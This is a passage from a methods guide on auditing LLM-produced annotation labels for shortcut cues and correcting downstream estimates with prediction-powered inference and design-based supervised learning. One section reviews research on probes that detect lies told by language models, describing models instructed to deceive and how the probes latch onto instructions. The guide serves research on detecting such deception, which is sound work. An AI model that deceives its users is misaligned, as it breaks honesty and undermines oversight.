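Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, made such a test set for car adverts. The task is to find the words in an advert that mention a given feature, such as parking sensors. They trained a small language model on labels that Gemini 3.6 Flash helped produce. The small model's F1 was 68.4% on adverts with the same kind of labels and 55.2% on 210 adverts that people labelled.

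The 13-point gap overstates the damage from the labels. The two sets contained different adverts, although differences in feature frequency explain almost none of the gap. Ventirozos and colleagues also checked 60 disagreements between the student and the human labels and found that about a third were the annotators' mistakes. For instance, one annotator had matched the words "DAB Radio" to an orange exterior pack. They did not test whether a surface cue caused the student's real errors.

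More data doesn't correct a labelling model's consistent errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a student's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P stands for the true label probabilities, P_S for the labelling model's and P̂ for the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger training set can reduce the second part by helping the student copy the labelling model more closely, but it leaves the first part unchanged.

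In their experiments, classifiers trained on a model's labels stopped improving earlier than classifiers trained on the original labels. With labels from a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on film reviews was 93.0%, compared with 93.8% with the original labels. On party manifestos, it was 71.5%, compared with 83.6%. Predictions were also less stable with the model's labels. Across five training runs, 30% of the predictions on manifestos stayed the same, compared with 82% with the original labels.

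A larger labelling model and a clearer task can give much better results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label 11,451 tweets according to whether they described a specific cyber threat. On average, four classifiers trained on these labels reached 98% of the F1 of classifiers trained on human labels. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had removed every tweet on which the two annotators disagreed. The classifiers trained on human labels also used only 1,497 tweets.

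### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

A student can learn a shortcut even from labels that are all correct. Lie detectors for language models are an example. Many are probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is true. Several teams collected training data by instructing a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. A probe trained on such data can learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie.

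In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers followed an instruction to play the character, and the true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Most of the probes separated true from false answers in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. When both kinds of answer followed the instruction to play the character, one probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing.

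Another test separated whether an answer was correct from whether it followed instructions. A model had to answer a simple sum in square brackets, and the researchers supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. Seven of the eight earlier probes had an AUC below 0.5, and six of those were at 0.17 or below. These seven had apparently learned to treat following instructions as a sign of truth. The eighth scored 0.96, but it had ranked the answers the wrong way round in the first test with the characters.

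### Choosing a repair

The table shows how several repairs could change the labels in the invented example. The perfect program's score always equals the share of labels that are correct.

| Repair | Answers kept | Correct labels | Score of the apology rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 85% | 90% |
| Mask the apologies and relabel with the model | 2,000 | 78% | 68% |
| Have the model answer two yes/no questions | 2,000 | 95% | 84% at most |
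| Relabel the 800 answers with an apology by hand | 2,000 | 94% | 83% |
| Balance the model's labels | 400 | 82% | 50% |
| Discard the labels and relabel everything by hand | 2,000 | 100% | 79% |

After every repair, the perfect program again ranks above the apology rule, but two of the repairs reduce the share of correct labels. A team that checked only whether the cue still predicted the labels could therefore choose a repair that makes the labels less accurate.

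### Masking the cue

The easiest repair is to hide the cue and run the labelling model again. If the cue is an apology, for example, a program can replace every apology phrase with a neutral placeholder without anyone reading the texts. Masking worked well for the celebrity names in Wang and Song's work because the texts still contained the evidence the models needed.

Masking the cue works badly if the model relies on it because it has trouble recognising the construct otherwise. In the invented example, the model misses 100 of the 180 refusals that contain no apology. If masking made it label apologetic answers as it labels the others, it would miss about 311 of the 560 refusals that contain an apology. The number of apologetic answers wrongly labelled as refusals would drop from 160 to about 5, but overall accuracy would still fall to 78%. The labels would no longer favour the apology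 rule, but they would count only about 350 answers as refusals, when the true number is 740.

Masking can also remove real evidence. If a chatbot's whole answer is "Sorry, no", deleting the apology leaves only "no", and deleting a longer phrase might remove the refusal itself. The auditor should read a sample of the masked texts and relabel a few hundred items before processing the whole dataset. If many clear refusals become "not refusal", masking is the wrong repair.

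For training data, the team must decide whether the student model sees the masked texts or the originals. Masking the cue only for the labelling model can improve the labels, but the student may still learn the cue if it remains correlated with the labels.

### Changing the instructions

A team can also keep the texts and change the labelling instructions. The new codebook might say that an apology alone does not make an answer a refusal, and include an example of each kind. The team could make a more thorough change by asking the two yes/no questions described earlier, whether the answer declines the request and whether it fulfils the request anyway. In the invented example, asking these questions leaves 100 of the 2,000 labels wrong, fewer than relabelling 800 answers by hand does.

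A real team may gain much less. Ventirozos and colleagues revised their prompt for matching phrases in car adverts to features and raised the F1 against human labels from 0.679 to 0.702. They measured this on the same human-checked records they used to develop the prompt, so the gain on new adverts could be even smaller.

New instructions can also replace one error with another. If the instructions warn about apologies, the model might label every apologetic answer helpful, including real refusals. In Wang and Song's experiment, a warning that experts would check the labels made the memory shortcut worse. The auditor should therefore repeat the matched-pair test and compare the new labels with human labels, separately for answers with and without an apology.

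The best balance between the two kinds of error also depends on how common the positive label is. The radiology simulation suggests that instructions should mainly prevent false positives for rare findings and missed cases for common ones. This advice is sensible if the errors are independent of the system being scored, but it doesn't remove a shortcut.

### Relabelling where the cue misleads

If neither change works well enough, people can relabel the items where the cue causes most of the errors. In the invented example, relabelling the 800 answers that contain an apology corrects 180 errors and raises label accuracy from 85% to 94%. The perfect program then scores 94% and the apology rule 83%. Relabelling 800 random answers would correct only about 120 errors. These figures are for relabelling without mistakes, so a real team would gain somewhat less.

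On the repaired labels, a student that copied the original labelling model would also correctly rank below the perfect program, scoring 91% against 94%. Balancing the dataset would not correct the ranking, because the remaining labels would still be the model's own and the copy would still score 100%.

The auditor can use the error rates from blind re-annotation to decide what to relabel first. In the invented sample, at least 20% of the labels were wrong in three of the four cells, and 10% were wrong in the fourth, which holds answers without an apology labelled "not refusal". The first three cells contain 200 errors among 900 answers, compared with 100 errors among 1,100 answers in the fourth, so each human label in the fourth cell corrects, on average, less than half as many errors.

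Relabelling only the answers that contain the cue can make a total less accurate. The model labelled 800 answers as refusals, close to the true 740 because the false refusals and the missed ones partly cancelled out. After people relabel the apologetic answers, most of the false refusals are gone, but the 100 refusals without an apology that the model missed are still mislabelled. The count falls to 660, further from the true number. A team that needs the number of refusals should also relabel some answers without an apology.

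Some teams instead relabel the items on which the model is least certain. Lu and Smith ranked the labels by the uncertainty in the model's predicted probabilities and replaced the most uncertain ones with the original labels. This did not improve the student models' accuracy on manifestos, which was 71.1%, compared with 71.5% without the repair. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples raised accuracy to 81.6%. However, this method requires running the labelling model several times, and it may have replaced more labels.

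Neither low confidence nor disagreement between repeated runs reliably reveals a shortcut, because a model can follow a cue confidently and give the same wrong label every time. In the invented matched-pair test, running the model twice on the same answers changed only 2% of the labels, while adding an apology changed 51%. The auditor should first choose items by the cue, then use uncertainty to look for other errors.

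### Balancing the dataset

Some cues remain a problem even when every label is correct. In the invented example, a system that looks only for apologies still scores 79% against those labels.

To balance the dataset, the team keeps equal numbers of refusals and other answers, both among the answers with an apology and among those without one. With correct labels, it could keep 240 of each with an apology and 180 of each without. The apology rule would then score exactly 50% on the 840 answers kept. Weighting the answers has the same effect without discarding any.

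The team should correct the labels before balancing them. If it balances the model's original labels, it can keep only 100 answers from each combination of apology and label, or 400 in total. The apology then no longer predicts the labels, so the surface-only baseline would no longer detect a problem, but 18% of the labels are wrong, compared with 15% before balancing.

Balancing a dataset also means that the cue no longer appears as often as it does in practice. Apologetic refusals are common, and a detector should handle them well. The team can use the balanced set to test whether a system depends on apologies, and the full set to estimate how often the system will be right in use.

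Adding examples that go against the cue avoids throwing data away. For their own lie detector, von Klinski and colleagues took simple facts like those used to train an earlier probe and added questions where the instructions told the model to give the wrong answer. They supplied both the true and the false answer to each of these questions and labelled them by truth, so the answer that followed the instructions was labelled false.

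On the bracket test, the resulting probe had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.11 for a version of the earlier probe adapted to chat. This is not surprising, because the researchers had designed the training data to pass this kind of test. The result for the characters is stronger evidence. When both answers came after the same instruction, the new probe reached 0.976 and the adapted one 0.885. The new training data also covered an extra topic, but the main change was the added questions.

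Teams can also rewrite existing items so that the cue no longer predicts the label, but someone then has to check every new text. For training data, they can instead give less weight to examples whose labels a surface-only model already predicts. As Namjoo and colleagues point out, changing how a model trains does not repair a test set.

### Pruning with Audit-Prune

Balancing several cues by hand is difficult because there are too many combinations. Namjoo and colleagues developed Audit-Prune to remove the items that contribute most to a surface-only baseline's success. It works on pairs of one true and one false answer. They applied it to the 790 pairs in TruthfulQA, using the six surface features from their audit.

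The method gives each pair i a score:

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| × |Δz_{i,f}| × 1[Δz_{i,f} and the average difference have the same sign]

Here, β_f is the weight of feature f in the logistic regression. Δz_{i,f} is the true answer's value for that feature minus the false answer's, measured in standard deviations. The last factor is 1 if this difference has the same sign as its average over the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

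For example, true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and contain more negations. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for length. If the true answer in a pair has two standard deviations more negations than the false one but is shorter, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the true answer in another pair has fewer negations but is one standard deviation longer, that pair scores 0.1. The method removes the first pair earlier because it strengthens the main cue.

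The full procedure is:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all the pairs and measure its AUC by cross-validation, keeping both answers to a question in the same fold.
2. If the AUC is above the chosen threshold, calculate the score of every pair and remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the regression to the remaining pairs, recalculate the AUC and the scores, and repeat step 2 until the AUC is at or below the threshold.
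4. Go through the removed pairs and put back each one that does not push the AUC above the threshold. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

Refitting matters because removing one cue changes how much the others contribute. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and removed them in order of score, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, the method could reach an AUC of 0.51 and keep 401 pairs. Step 4 often restored 50 pairs or more.

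The chosen threshold of 0.53 left 476 pairs, or 60% of the original set, with at least one pair in each of the 37 question categories. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 (95% interval 0.503 to 0.557), and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. These new figures are probably a little optimistic, because the pairs were selected to make this same AUC low.

### What the pruned test measures

To check whether pruning had changed the benchmark too much, Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models by accuracy on the full set and again on the pruned set. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. Pruning therefore changed the ranking somewhat more than an average random cut, but not by an unusual amount.

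A preserved ranking is useful for continuity, but it is weak evidence that the repair worked. A good repair should have lowered the rank of any models that had scored well by using the cues. Most of the 14 models were also small and old by late 2026, so the same repair could change the ranking of current models.

The test with inverted cues is more informative. A language model wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had surface features typical of true answers, such as more negations, and the true answer was a plain positive statement. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on nine language models' representations of text from either the full TruthfulQA or the pruned set.

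Eight of the nine classifiers did better on the inverted pairs after training on the pruned set, and the improvement was statistically significant for five. These are four of the results, along with those for 131 other pairs written without any attempt to control the cues:

| Source of the text representations | Inverted pairs, full training set | Inverted pairs, pruned training set | Natural pairs, full training set | Natural pairs, pruned training set |
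|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

Training on random subsets of the same size did not produce these gains, so the gains came from removing these particular pairs rather than from shrinking the training set. On the natural pairs, seven of the nine classifiers did slightly worse after pruning, but none of the changes was significant.

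Pruning did not remove the cues entirely. Two of the nine classifiers still got fewer than half of the inverted pairs right. A classifier that used only the six features scored 0% on those pairs whether it trained on the full or the pruned set, because even small weights are enough to choose the wrong answer when every cue points towards it.

### Comparison with AFLite

AFLite, an older method, doesn't need a list of features. It uses a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. It then trains many simple classifiers on the embeddings and removes the items whose labels they predict most easily. Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to pairs and stopped at the same number of pairs, 476. The six features still predicted the remaining labels with an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite, 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 after random removal.

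This comparison favours Audit-Prune, because the measure uses the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to neutralise. AFLite might remove cues that those features miss, but an embedding also represents meaning, so AFLite can remove an item because the classifiers predicted its label from the construct itself. Audit-Prune makes it easier to see why a pair was removed, but its result covers only the listed features, so a bag-of-words classifier could still detect a give-away phrase in the pruned set.

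Audit-Prune can also remove legitimate items, such as questions whose true answer is "no". In a set of refusals, a similar method would tend to remove apologetic refusals even if their labels were correct. A team should therefore keep the full dataset, read a sample of the removed items, and check which topics or groups lost the most items. Audit-Prune does not correct labels, so the team has to correct wrong ones first, as with balancing.

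### Discarding the labels

If most of the items need relabelling, it may be better to start again. Labels are also not worth repairing if they only record which model or prompt produced a text, or if the text no longer contains the evidence for a correct label. Turner and Kurzeja, for example, advise against using HaluEval.

For a test set, a few hundred good labels are often more useful than thousands of doubtful ones. On 300 randomly chosen answers with correct human labels, the invented apology rule would score about 79%, with a 95% interval of roughly ±5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish the rule from a perfect program, but not to separate two systems that differ by a point or two.

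Discarding model labels can improve a trained classifier. Kurniawan and colleagues also trained their four classifiers on all the human and model labels together. Three of the four had a lower average F1 than when trained on the 1,497 human labels alone, although one of these differed by only 0.002. The model had labelled almost eight times as many tweets as the people had, so its errors could easily outweigh the human labels. A team should check whether the model's labels help by comparing classifiers trained with and without them on a human-labelled test set.

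### Repeating the audit

After every repair, the auditor should fit a new surface-only baseline to the repaired labels. An auditor who reuses the old one could miss a cue that the repair created, such as a placeholder that appears mostly in refusals. A repair can also reverse a cue. In RewardBench, an attempt to stop systems from favouring long answers left the shorter answer correct more often.

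The auditor should compare the new result with the result on human labels rather than aim for 50%. After people relabel the 800 apologetic answers in the invented example, the apology rule matches 83% of the repaired labels and 79% of the correct ones. The remaining 4-point gap comes from answers without an apology, where the model still misses many refusals.

The human labels for this check should come from items that the team did not use to choose the repair. If the team revised its prompt until the model labeled 200 sampled answers correctly, those answers cannot show how well the prompt works on the rest.

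The new audit should also include a test that the repair was not designed to pass. Von Klinski and colleagues tested an earlier probe that works by asking a model, after each answer, whether it lied. On Gemma 4, the probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for specific unwanted correlations. But its AUC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same instruction to play a character, probably because of a correlation that none of the three tests covered.

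## Correcting statistical estimates made from the labels

A team that only needs a number, such as the share of answers that are refusals, can correct that number without repairing every label. It can use a human-labelled sample to estimate how far the model's errors have shifted the number, then adjust for the shift. The same method works for comparisons between groups and for regressions.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

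In the invented example, the labelling model gets 15% of the answers wrong. The table compares its labels with labels that have the same error rate but are wrong at random:

| Labels | Refusals overall | With an apology | Without an apology | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37% | 70% | 15% | 55 |
| Wrong at random | 41% | 64% | 25.5% | 38.5 |
| From the labelling model | 40% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 79 |

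Both sets of imperfect labels come close to the true overall share, but they distort the gap in opposite directions. Random errors make the two groups look more alike. If a random share e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which here reduces it from 55 points to 38.5. The labelling model counts too many of the apologetic answers as refusals and too few of the others, so the gap grows to 79 points.

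Cue-dependent errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 37% of requests. The first apologises in 90% of its refusals and 30% of its other answers. The second apologises in 50% of its refusals and 10% of its other answers. If the labelling model makes errors at the same rates as before, its labels will give refusal rates of 47% for the first chatbot and 31% for the second.

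Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't correct the estimate. A 95% interval from its 2,000 labels would be only about ±3 points around the gap of 79, so it would exclude the true value. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

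Errors in real labels can also cancel out, leaving the total correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), the small model Zephyr-7B labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, exactly the share in the human labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. Two other small models labelled 71% and 75% of the tweets as hate speech, so a researcher who compared only the totals would have chosen Zephyr and trusted it too much.

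An overall agreement score can also hide such differences. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend separating small errors from large ones when labels are on an ordered scale, because a label several steps off usually harms later analysis more than one a single step off.

### How often model labels give false conclusions

In a replication study, researchers repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain keyword with texts that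 did not, so labeling errors that depended on the keyword could directly affect the result.

When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two cases weighted equally, the overall risk of a false conclusion was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models.

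Labels assigned at random produced a false difference 8% of the time, although they missed 93% of real differences. The models' much higher rate of false differences suggests that many of their errors were related to the groups being compared.

The study probably overstates the risk somewhat, because it treats results from human labels as the truth. If a test gives a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's, the study counts this as a false conclusion, though the results are almost the same. False differences were most common near the 0.05 threshold but also occurred well away from it. The models were also older than the best ones of late 2026.

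Highly accurate labels could still lead to false conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half of the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict this risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before they see any results, and by reporting every combination they tried. A stricter option is to register the analysis before the model it will use has been released.

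More capable models reduced the risk of accidental errors, but with diminishing returns. The risk was 37% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 32% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Human labels helped more, especially in preventing findings of differences that don't exist.

### The correction

Let mᵢ be the model's label for answer i and yᵢ the human label, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The average human label equals the average model label plus the average difference between the two:

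mean of y = mean of m + mean of (y − m)

The team knows m for every answer but y only for the sample, so it has to estimate the last term. If πᵢ is the probability that answer i was included in the sample, the corrected estimate is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers all N answers, and the second covers only those in the sample. Dividing by πᵢ applies the same sampling weights as in the re-annotation. Averaged over all the samples the auditor could have drawn, the second term equals the model's error, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the model's labels are, provided the human labels are correct.

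In the invented example, the auditor drew 50 answers from each of the four combinations of apology and model label:

| Cell | Sum of human minus model labels | Weight (1/π) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, labelled refusal | −11 | 14 | −154 |
| Apology, labelled not refusal | +10 | 2 | +20 |
| No apology, labelled refusal | −10 | 2 | −20 |
| No apology, labelled not refusal | +5 | 22 | +110 |
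| Total | | | −44 |

The model therefore counted about 44 too many refusals, or 2.2% of the 2,000 answers. Subtracting this from 40% gives a corrected share of 37.8%, close to the true 37%.

To correct the gap, the auditor does the same calculation within each group. Among the 800 answers with an apology, the weighted differences add up to −134, which lowers the share of refusals from 87.5% to 70.8%. Among the other 1,200, they add up to +90, which raises it from 8.3% to 15.8%. The corrected gap is 55 percentage points.

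### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a general version of this correction that also works for regressions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace its structure to older statistical methods for missing data, with the human labels outside the sample treated as missing. They list three assumptions for the basic version:

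- The labelled items are a random sample of the items the team wants to describe.
- The labelling model was not trained on the human labels used for the correction.
- The inputs to the model and the explanatory variables are available for every item.

Violating the second assumption makes the intervals too narrow. For a similar reason, a team that has already used its human labels to revise the prompt needs new human labels for the correction.

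Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning (DSL), which allows some items to have a higher chance of selection than others. The chances must be known and above zero for every item, and the human labels must be correct. DSL first trains a simple model to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the item. It then gives each item a corrected value:

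corrected value = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the predicted human label, and Rᵢ is 1 if the item is in the sample and 0 if not. For items outside the sample, the corrected value is the prediction. DSL predicts the labels in each fold with a model trained on the other folds, as in cross-validation.

The corrected values replace the labels as the outcome in a regression, but they are useless as labels for single items. If g is the model's label, as in PPI, an apologetic answer that the model wrongly labeled a refusal gets a corrected value of 1 + 14 × (0 − 1) = −13. The large negative value compensates for similar errors outside the sample.

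*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends the Python package ppi_py for prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the R package dsl for design-based supervised learning (DSL).

### Why one sample answers one question and not the other

The corrected estimate also needs an interval. For a sample drawn from separate cells, the variance is approximately:

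variance = Σ (N_h / N)² × s_h² / n_h

N_h is the number of answers in cell h, n_h is the number sampled from it, and s_h² is the variance of the difference between the human and model labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a version with an extra factor that makes the interval slightly narrower when the sample includes a large part of a cell.

The 95% interval for the overall share of refusals is 37.8% plus or minus about 6 points. It includes both the true 37% and the model's 40%, so the sample is not enough to show that the model's total is wrong. The interval for the gap runs from about 42 to 68 points. This excludes the 79 points calculated from the model's labels, so the auditor can conclude that those labels exaggerate the gap.

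The model overstates the share of refusals by about 17 points among answers with an apology and understates it by about 7.5 points among the others. These errors mostly cancel out in the overall share, leaving 2.2 points, but add up to 24 points in the gap between the two groups. The estimated error is therefore about 11 times as large for the gap as for the overall share, although the interval is only twice as wide.

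To narrow the interval for the overall share to about ±3 points, the auditor would need roughly 500 human labels, most of them from the two largest cells, which produce 98% of the variance. Even then, the auditor could only just distinguish 37% from 40%.

### When human labels alone do as well

In this sample, the team would get the same 37.8% without the correction, since the weighted human labels alone give 756 refusals among 2,000 answers. The correction adds no information because the auditor had already used the model's labels to divide the answers into cells.

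With a simple random sample, the correction can make the estimate more precise. These are the approximate 95% margins for 200 randomly chosen answers from the invented set:

| Method | Share of refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.7 points | ±11.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.4 points | ±11.1 points |
| PPI with the best weight | ±4.9 points | ±10.6 points |

The last row uses PPI++, an extension of PPI that gives the model's labels a weight λ between 0 and 1. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) defines the best weight as:

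λ = Cov(y, m) / Var(m)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. For the share of refusals in the invented example, the best weight is 0.162 / 0.24 = 0.68. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 375 human labels alone.

The gain is much smaller for the gap, where the weighted correction helps only as much as about 50 extra human labels. Much of the agreement between the model and the people comes from the apology, so the model's labels are less informative about which answers are refusals once the auditor separates answers with an apology from those without one. A correction may therefore help least when the research question is about the cue itself.

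Ordinary PPI can be less precise than human labels alone. When the labelled sample is a small part of the data, Song and colleagues' variance formula implies that PPI helps only if 2 × Cov(y, m) is greater than Var(m), that is, only if the best weight is above one half.

The evidence from real data is mixed. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI, DSL and human labels alone on four datasets: product reviews, British newspaper articles, short biographies and German tweets. The machine labels came from three language models and a smaller classifier trained on human labels. Most of the explanatory variables in the regressions were surface features, such as text length or the number of capital letters.

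On average, DSL and PPI both came closer than human labels alone to the result from labelling everything by hand, and DSL usually came closest. On the newspaper articles, however, DSL did worse than PPI and human labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the reason. Their smallest sample size was 200 human labels because both methods were unstable with fewer.

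Wang and Li tested three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on news sentences, social media comments and reports of protests. DSL estimates had 7% to 18% less error than estimates from human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary PPI was slightly worse than human labels alone for all three models on the comments and the protest reports.

When Wang and Li replaced each label with the model's probabilities for every category, the error of PPI fell by 3% to 21% and that of DSL by 1% to 4%. Without human labels, using probabilities helped in only five of the nine combinations. A team that plans to correct its estimates should therefore ask the model for probabilities and save them.

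In the replication study of 37 tasks, using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the risk of a false conclusion to about 20%, lower than with any method that used model labels. Adding human labels to the model's without a correction still produced differences in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. DSL greatly reduced this rate, and a related method lowered it to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrected estimates had wider intervals, so they missed many more real differences.

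These results may differ because the replication study counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance, while the other two measured how far an estimate was from the correct value. Many of the replicated datasets were also small, so 1,000 human labels covered much of the data and the model's labels could add little. A team can compare the confidence intervals with and without the model's labels on its own data, but it should choose the method before looking at the estimates.

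### Labels as explanatory variables

PPI and DSL are easiest to apply when the label is the outcome. A label can also be the explanatory variable, for example when a team wants to know whether users who receive a refusal are less likely to return. Suppose a refusal makes users 20 percentage points less likely to return, and the apology has no effect. The labelling model's errors would reduce the measured difference to 13.5 points, because each group would contain answers that belong in the other.

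The dsl package can correct explanatory variables as well as outcomes. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) proposes a method that needs no new data. It splits the original data into independent parts, builds a separate measure of the same thing from each part, and uses one measure to correct for errors in another. This kind of correction depends on the measures having unrelated errors, so it would not remove a shortcut they share.

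### Errors in the human labels

The correction replaces the model's bias with any bias in the human labels. Suppose the annotators in the invented sample had accepted 6 of the 11 false refusals that contain an apology. The corrected share of refusals would be 42% instead of 37.8%, further from the truth than the model's own 40%, and the gap would be 65 points instead of 55. The interval would not reveal the error, and would be slightly narrower.

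Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem by running DSL on the combined label of two human coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The estimated share of positive items was off by less than one percentage point, but estimates of a regression slope with a true value of 1 fell between 0.15 and 0.59, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. As with the labelling model in the invented example, the errors hardly affected the total but badly distorted a comparison.

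One solution is to have an expert review a random part of the sample that human coders labelled. A first correction uses the expert's labels to adjust the coders' labels, and a second uses the adjusted labels to correct the model's. In simulations, this method removed nearly all of the bias. It was also 10% to 17% more accurate than using the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels contained useful information.

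The expert can review mostly items on which the coders disagreed, but every item in the sample needs some chance of review, because both coders may have made the same mistake. The method also assumes that the expert is right. If the expert mistakes an apology for a refusal, the corrected estimate will contain that error too.
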